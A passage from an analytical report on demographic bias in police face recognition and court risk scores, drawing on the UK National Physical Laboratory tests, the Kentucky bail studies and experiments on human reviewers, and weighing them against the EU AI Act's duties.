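Washington State has a law that applies much more directly to police AI. Since July 2021, a state or local agency that uses face recognition must require the supplier to provide a technical connection that lets independent testers examine the system's accuracy and any unfair differences between groups, such as those defined by skin tone, sex or age. If the tests reveal material unfair differences, the supplier must develop and carry out a plan to reduce them within 90 days.

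In some ways this rule is stricter than the Act. A supplier in Washington cannot refuse outside tests, whereas a European provider normally has to open its system only to the authorities or, where the Act requires one, to an outside assessor. The 90-day limit also gives the agency a clear deadline to enforce. But Washington's law does not define a "material" difference, and it does not require anyone to run or pay for the independent tests it allows.

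No published test seems to have led to a correction under the 90-day rule. Perhaps nobody ran suitable tests, the results were good, or the agency and the supplier never published the results. The law is therefore a useful model for drafting similar rules, but it provides no evidence that its own rule reduces bias. Even a documented improvement would be hard to attribute to the law, because many suppliers already submit their software to NIST. Microsoft, one of the companies named in *Gender Shades*, publicly supported the law, so the law may partly require what large suppliers were already willing to do.

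### When companies stop selling a product

Some companies have responded to criticism by withdrawing products. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM said it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition. Amazon suspended police use of its Rekognition software for a year and later extended the suspension indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to US police departments until the country had a national law on it. In 2022 Microsoft also announced that it would retire features that inferred emotions, sex and age from faces, citing doubts about whether software can read emotions.

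Public pressure over policing is a more likely immediate cause of these decisions than new test results, because the three companies acted within days of one another during the protests. The audits may have contributed, since all three companies had appeared in them. The decisions did not result from a legal duty to correct bias.

Withdrawing a product counts as mitigation if the aim is to protect people from that product. If software is meant to detect anger or lies from a face and the underlying idea is unsound, more balanced training data will not fix it, and withdrawal may be the only adequate remedy. But withdrawal does not make the remaining products fairer. Police could still buy face recognition from specialised suppliers, whose software might make more or fewer errors about minorities than the products it replaced. A withdrawal can also cover less than it appears to. The news site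 The Verge reported in 2023 that IBM had signed a contract with the British government to develop a biometrics platform for police and immigration services.

*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes a case outside policing where withdrawing software more clearly solved the problem. Twitter used software to choose which part of a photograph to show in a preview, and both outside researchers and its own staff confirmed that it favoured white faces. Twitter stopped using the software for most previews and showed the full picture instead, a harmless alternative that required no choice between faces. But a police force that gives up a face search may have to rely on officers or witnesses, who also make mistakes, to recognise a suspect.

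European police have also abandoned AI tools, but not always because of bias. In October 2024, Spain's national police stopped using VeriPol, a program that estimated whether a crime report was false, according to the Spanish news outlet Civio. The police said its results had no validity in court, so the withdrawal should not be counted as an early success of the AI Act. After December 2027, researchers will need to ask why each product disappeared and what replaced it.

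### How far these cases apply to the Act

The Act combines features of these cases but lacks some of those that seem to have made the public audits effective.

| | Usual tester | Published results | Duty to correct bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, most police tools | The provider | None required | Yes |
| New York City | An independent auditor | Summary of impact ratios | No |
| Washington State | Independent testers, if any come forward | Rate of false matches, in an agency report | Yes, within 90 days |
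| *Gender Shades* | Outside researchers | Error rates by group, with company names | No |

The companies in *Gender Shades* faced embarrassment in front of many potential customers. Researchers could buy access to their products, run the same photographs through them and later repeat the test. But when a company sells a reoffending score to only one customer, a national probation service, outsiders cannot normally use the score, its register entry is not public, and the service may have no other supplier. Publicity is therefore unlikely to put the same pressure on the company unless a regulator, a court or the probation service releases test results.

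The Act gives regulators powers of inspection and correction that the researchers did not have. If regulators used these powers often, companies would have a reason to reduce bias even without publicity. New York's experience suggests that the powers will have little effect if regulators wait for complaints.

The effect of rules and audits also depends on the type of product. Developers of face analysis software could reduce errors by training it on more varied faces, and everyone could agree on the correct answers in the test. With a reoffending score, people can dispute both the records and the choice of fairness measure. Its developer may therefore make smaller and more contested improvements than Microsoft or Megvii did, even if the law is well enforced. Early effects are more likely to appear in face recognition for the police.

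## Do better-tested systems lead to fairer police and court decisions?

Better-tested systems do not by themselves lead to fairer decisions. Police choose how strong a face match must be, whose face to search for and whether to believe the result, and judges choose when to ignore a risk score. After a laboratory found that Britain's national face search made more false matches for women and Black people, police chiefs raised the threshold for a match, then reversed the change a month later. In Kentucky, judges who had to consult a risk score overrode its lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants. In experiments, people who check a biased system's advice often follow it.

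Suppose a risk score wrongly flags 100 of 500 non-reoffenders in each of two groups, a false positive rate of 20% for both. If judges release 40 of those 100 people in the first group but only 10 in the second, they detain 12% of the first group's non-reoffenders and 18% of the second's. The developer's test of the score, though correct, could not show this gap. Judges could also narrow a gap by correcting for a score that overstates one group's risk, so researchers have to measure the decisions as well as the software.

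### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, mainly regulates the product. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, through features it builds in or measures it tells the deployer to take. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as appropriate and proportionate, to:

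- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 adds that the deployer must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires anyone to check whether officers override the system as often for one ethnic group as for another.

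Article 14 also requires two people to separately confirm a biometric match. According to a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu, one of them may be the person operating the system, and automatic log entries may be enough to record both checks. An operator and a detective could each look at the same pair of photographs and click "confirm". The word "separately" suggests that the second person should not simply endorse the first one's answer, but the Act does not require the force to hide that answer from the second person.

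Lawmakers can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities from the two-person rule. The rest of Article 14 would still apply, so an officer who confirmed a match alone would at least need a system that allows the officer to disagree with its result.

### From the Bridges judgment to a laboratory test

The Act does not bind British police, but their use of face recognition is unusually well documented, with records of a court ruling, laboratory tests and what police did next.

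Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued South Wales Police for using live face recognition at two places in Cardiff when he was present. In August 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had left its officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. It also found that the force's data protection assessment was inadequate, and that the force had breached its equality duty because it had never tried to establish whether the software was biased by race or sex.

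The judges did not find that the software was biased. They held that the force still had its own duty to investigate, even though the manufacturer had kept its training data confidential. The force also argued that officers reviewed matches before acting. The court answered that people make mistakes too, particularly when identifying faces, and that reviewing matches could not replace investigating the software.

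A year later, London's Metropolitan Police got government funding to test the accuracy and fairness of face recognition in real policing, according to the test report by Britain's measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory (2023). South Wales Police also used the software, which came from the Japanese company NEC.

The result depended on the threshold. With a watchlist of 178,000 images, live recognition produced no false positives at 0.64 or above, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. Between 0.60 and 0.62 it produced eight, with no statistically significant difference between groups. Below 0.60, Black people had significantly more false positives, and the laboratory recommended a threshold of at least 0.6. Eight errors are too few to rule out a moderate bias, so the test is better evidence for using a high threshold than for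 the software's fairness.

The Metropolitan Police adopted 0.6 for live use. In 2024–25, 2,067 of its 2,077 alerts were correct and led to 962 arrests, according to a briefing by POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office. The ten false alerts were 0.0003% of the faces scanned, or about 0.5% of the alerts. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black, according to the force's annual report. Ten cases are too few to separate bias in the software from the effect of where police parked the cameras and whom they put on the watchlist.

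### The national face search

The laboratory next tested a different product, made by the German company Cognitec. Police use it to compare a suspect's photograph with about 19 million custody images in the Police National Database. They run around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test.

For the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), researchers photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them in a database of about 180,000 images, balanced by sex and ethnic group. The database contained another picture of the volunteer in 3,513 searches but not in 3,914 others, where any match above the threshold was therefore wrong. The table shows how often the software found the right person in the first set of searches and returned a wrong one in the second.

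| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong match: white | Wrong match: Asian | Wrong match: Black | Wrong match: Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate for Black women was almost 100 times the 0.1% rate for white women. The exact ratio is uncertain because the test included only 60 Black women and white women had hardly any false matches, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between white people and the other two groups. False matches could be more common in real use at the same threshold, because the police database is about 100 times as large as the test database.

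Even at a high threshold of 0.90, the software found 98% of the Asian volunteers, 91% of the white volunteers and 87% of the Black volunteers. It would therefore miss Black offenders more often, but also Black people who were missing or found dead, if police used it to identify them.

The people at risk from a false match are those already in the database, usually people who resemble the person in the search photograph. The risk to each group therefore also depends on whom police search for. The National Physical Laboratory calculated that, at a threshold of 0.70, white men would make up 4% of top wrong candidates if police searched equally often for men and women of each ethnic group, and 29% if searches followed the pattern of arrests.

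The same calculation shows how the two sources of bias combine. Black women account for about 1% of the arrests the laboratory used but would make up 9% of the top wrong candidates. White men account for 69% of the arrests but would make up 29% of those candidates. A force could use less biased software and still expose one group to more false matches by searching for its members more often.

### What police did with the threshold

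Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the laboratory's report became public. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about losing leads, and the council reversed the order the following month.

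At 25,000 searches a month, this is a drop from about 14,000 searches with a possible match to 3,500. The police's concern was reasonable if many of the lost candidates were the right people. But in the laboratory, even raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of correct matches. Either most of the lost candidates were wrong, or blurred CCTV images of the right people scored much lower than the volunteers' clear photographs. Police could have found out which by following up a sample of the lost matches, but they do not seem to have published such a check.

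The government has refused to disclose the threshold the police use. The Home Office wrote that, at this threshold, the software found the right person in over 99% of searches where that person was in the database. In the laboratory's results, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the gaps between groups were large.

Its main defence was that a trained operator and an investigating officer look at every possible match and seek other evidence. Wilding and Boffey note that forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. Nobody knows, however, how many people police had questioned by mistake. The laboratory tested only the software, so its results cannot show whether the human checks removed the bias.

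The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC), which represents the elected officials who oversee the police, said police had put the technology into use without adequate safeguards. The data protection regulator, the ICO, had learned of the bias only days before publication. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with the government and police.

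### What has happened in 2026

The government has bought replacement software from the French company Idemia. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of its test of the software says it can be highly accurate at settings with no significant difference between groups. It adds that police can consider changing the settings later "as a matter of operational policy". With better software, police would lose fewer leads by using a fair setting, but they could still choose a different one.

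In December 2025, the government expected to begin operational testing in early 2026. By November 2026, it was promising that police forces could adopt the software from 2027, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

Meanwhile, the police inspectorate examined how officers used the existing search. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells face comparison software, summarises the findings published in November. Police made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. This figure may not cover the same searches as the earlier 56% and 14%, but it gives no sign that police had returned to the stricter threshold. The government had relied on human checks as a safeguard, but the inspectorate found that some officers relied too heavily on possible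 matches without enough further checks. Forces also did not always record their searches.

The data protection regulator, the ICO, reached a similar view of police practice after auditing five forces. *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that compliance was uneven, and weaker for searches of recorded images than for live use. Essex Police paused its live cameras after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

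On 4 November, the government announced a law requiring independent tests for bias, and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomed the plan but asked who would decide whether a particular use was acceptable. The commissioner had also seen forces use live recognition in different ways. The 2024 reversal shows why the question of who decides matters. Police already had the test results, so a compulsory test would not have prevented it.

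### Kentucky's judges

Courts provide a longer record of how people use risk scores. In June 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Release without money bail became the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants, but judges could depart from it if they gave a reason.

Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) examined more than one million criminal cases. Risk assessment changed how judges set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Failures to appear in court and new offences before trial also increased. Risk assessment had no effect on the racial gap in detention once Stevenson accounted for differences in regional trends.

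In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright looked at the first bail decision. Before the law, judges granted release without money bail to similar shares of Black and white defendants. Afterwards, the share rose to a little over 25% for Black defendants and more than 35% for white defendants, a gap of about ten percentage points.

Albright gives two reasons. First, judges in counties with larger white populations followed the new default more often, so white defendants would have benefited more even if each judge had treated everyone alike. Second, individual judges overrode the default more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white ones. The first reason largely reconciles the two studies, since Stevenson's adjustment for regional trends removes such differences. The second is better evidence of unequal treatment, though judges may have known facts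 about the defendants that were missing from the data.

The studies show that the same recommendation can affect two groups differently because judges choose when to follow it. Neither study tests whether Kentucky's score itself was biased.

### Newer studies of judges

Later research also finds that judges use scores selectively. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), by Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, found that in felony sentencing in Virginia, defendants with high scores received longer sentences and those with low scores shorter ones, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants, whom the score rated as high-risk. This was not necessarily an error, since courts have long treated youth as a reason for a milder sentence. Forcing judges to follow the score more closely would therefore also have changed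 their aims in sentencing.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang estimated that 90% of bail judges in one large American city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better in both accuracy and fairness. A right to override therefore protects defendants only if the person using it has better information or judgment than the system.

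The study with the strongest design is a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge received a risk assessment in randomly chosen cases. Kosuke Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023). The assessment had little effect on decisions overall or on racial differences, but it seemed to widen an existing difference between men and women. Random assignment makes this evidence more convincing than a comparison before and after a law, but the trial covered one county and the results by group are only suggestive.

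Judges can also respond differently to the same risk score depending on the defendant. In *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants* (2020), Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan gave 340 American judges an invented drug case. The same risk information made the judges less likely to imprison a relatively affluent defendant and more likely to imprison a poor one. Judges may have seen poverty as a reason for less blame when they had no risk information, and as a sign of danger when they did.

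### Do human reviewers notice bias?

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's research centre, reports the most relevant European experiment. About 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. Their own preferences also influenced the outcome, so fair advice did not guarantee fair decisions.

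*No Thoughts Just AI* (Kyra Wilson and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect among 528 people who screened job applicants. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one race, they favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. A reviewer who sees one applicant at a time cannot easily notice such a pattern, and neither can a probation officer who sees one client's score.

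In Ben Green and Yiling Chen's *Disparate Interactions* (2019), members of the public predicted whether real American defendants would reoffend or miss court. Those shown a risk score could not judge its accuracy well, and it raised their estimates more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white ones. Trained judges might do better, but the Kentucky results give little reason to assume so.

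Checking faces is a different task, because the reviewer can compare two pictures directly. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), David White and colleagues asked people to find a match in a list of eight faces that software had selected. They were wrong about half the time with adult faces. Passport officers who did this work daily did no better than students, while specialist examiners did about 20 percentage points better. Experience alone is therefore a poor measure of the "competence" Article 14 requires, and a force would do better to test its reviewers. Two untested officers may also make the same mistake, because the software has selected faces that look alike.

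None of these experiments reproduces a police investigation, where an alibi or a phone record can expose a false match. They are good evidence that reviewing the output alone is a weak safeguard, but weaker evidence about reviews that also use independent facts.

### Which of the Act's duties affect these choices

The Act covers some of the choices made after a bias test, but it regulates the provider's instructions more closely than the decisions of police and judges.

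| Choice | Main duty | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Provider tests the system and states its accuracy; police follow the instructions | The instructions may allow several thresholds |
| Whom to search for | Link to a crime or missing person; authorisation for targeted searches of recorded footage | Whether police search for some groups more often |
| Whether to trust a match | Trained overseers; two-person check unless the law exempts police | Whether the reviewers can spot a false match |
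| When to override a score | Overseers must be able to do so | Whether they do so equally for each group |
| The final judgment | No duty on its content | Appeals and discrimination law |

A European police force that lowered its threshold as the British police did would breach Article 26 if the provider's instructions set a higher minimum. If the instructions allowed both settings, the change would comply with the instructions. A provider that wants to keep its customer therefore has a reason to allow a wide range of thresholds, although it would then have to test the system's performance across that range.

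Another part of Article 26 would have made the September 2024 warning harder to disregard. If deployers have reason to think a system endangers fundamental rights even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority. A laboratory result showing false matches many times as common among Black people could give them such a reason. The police might answer that human review removes the danger, and the authority would then have to ask for evidence.

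The Act has no comparable trigger for overrides. The impact assessment that public bodies must make before first use could identify the problem, but Kentucky's gap appeared only after judges had started using the score. A probation service could find such a gap by recording each recommendation, the officer's decision and the reason for any difference, then comparing the decisions made about people with similar scores. It would need data on ethnic origin, and it is unclear whether Article 4a allows the service to use such data when it suspects bias in the officers' decisions rather than in the system.
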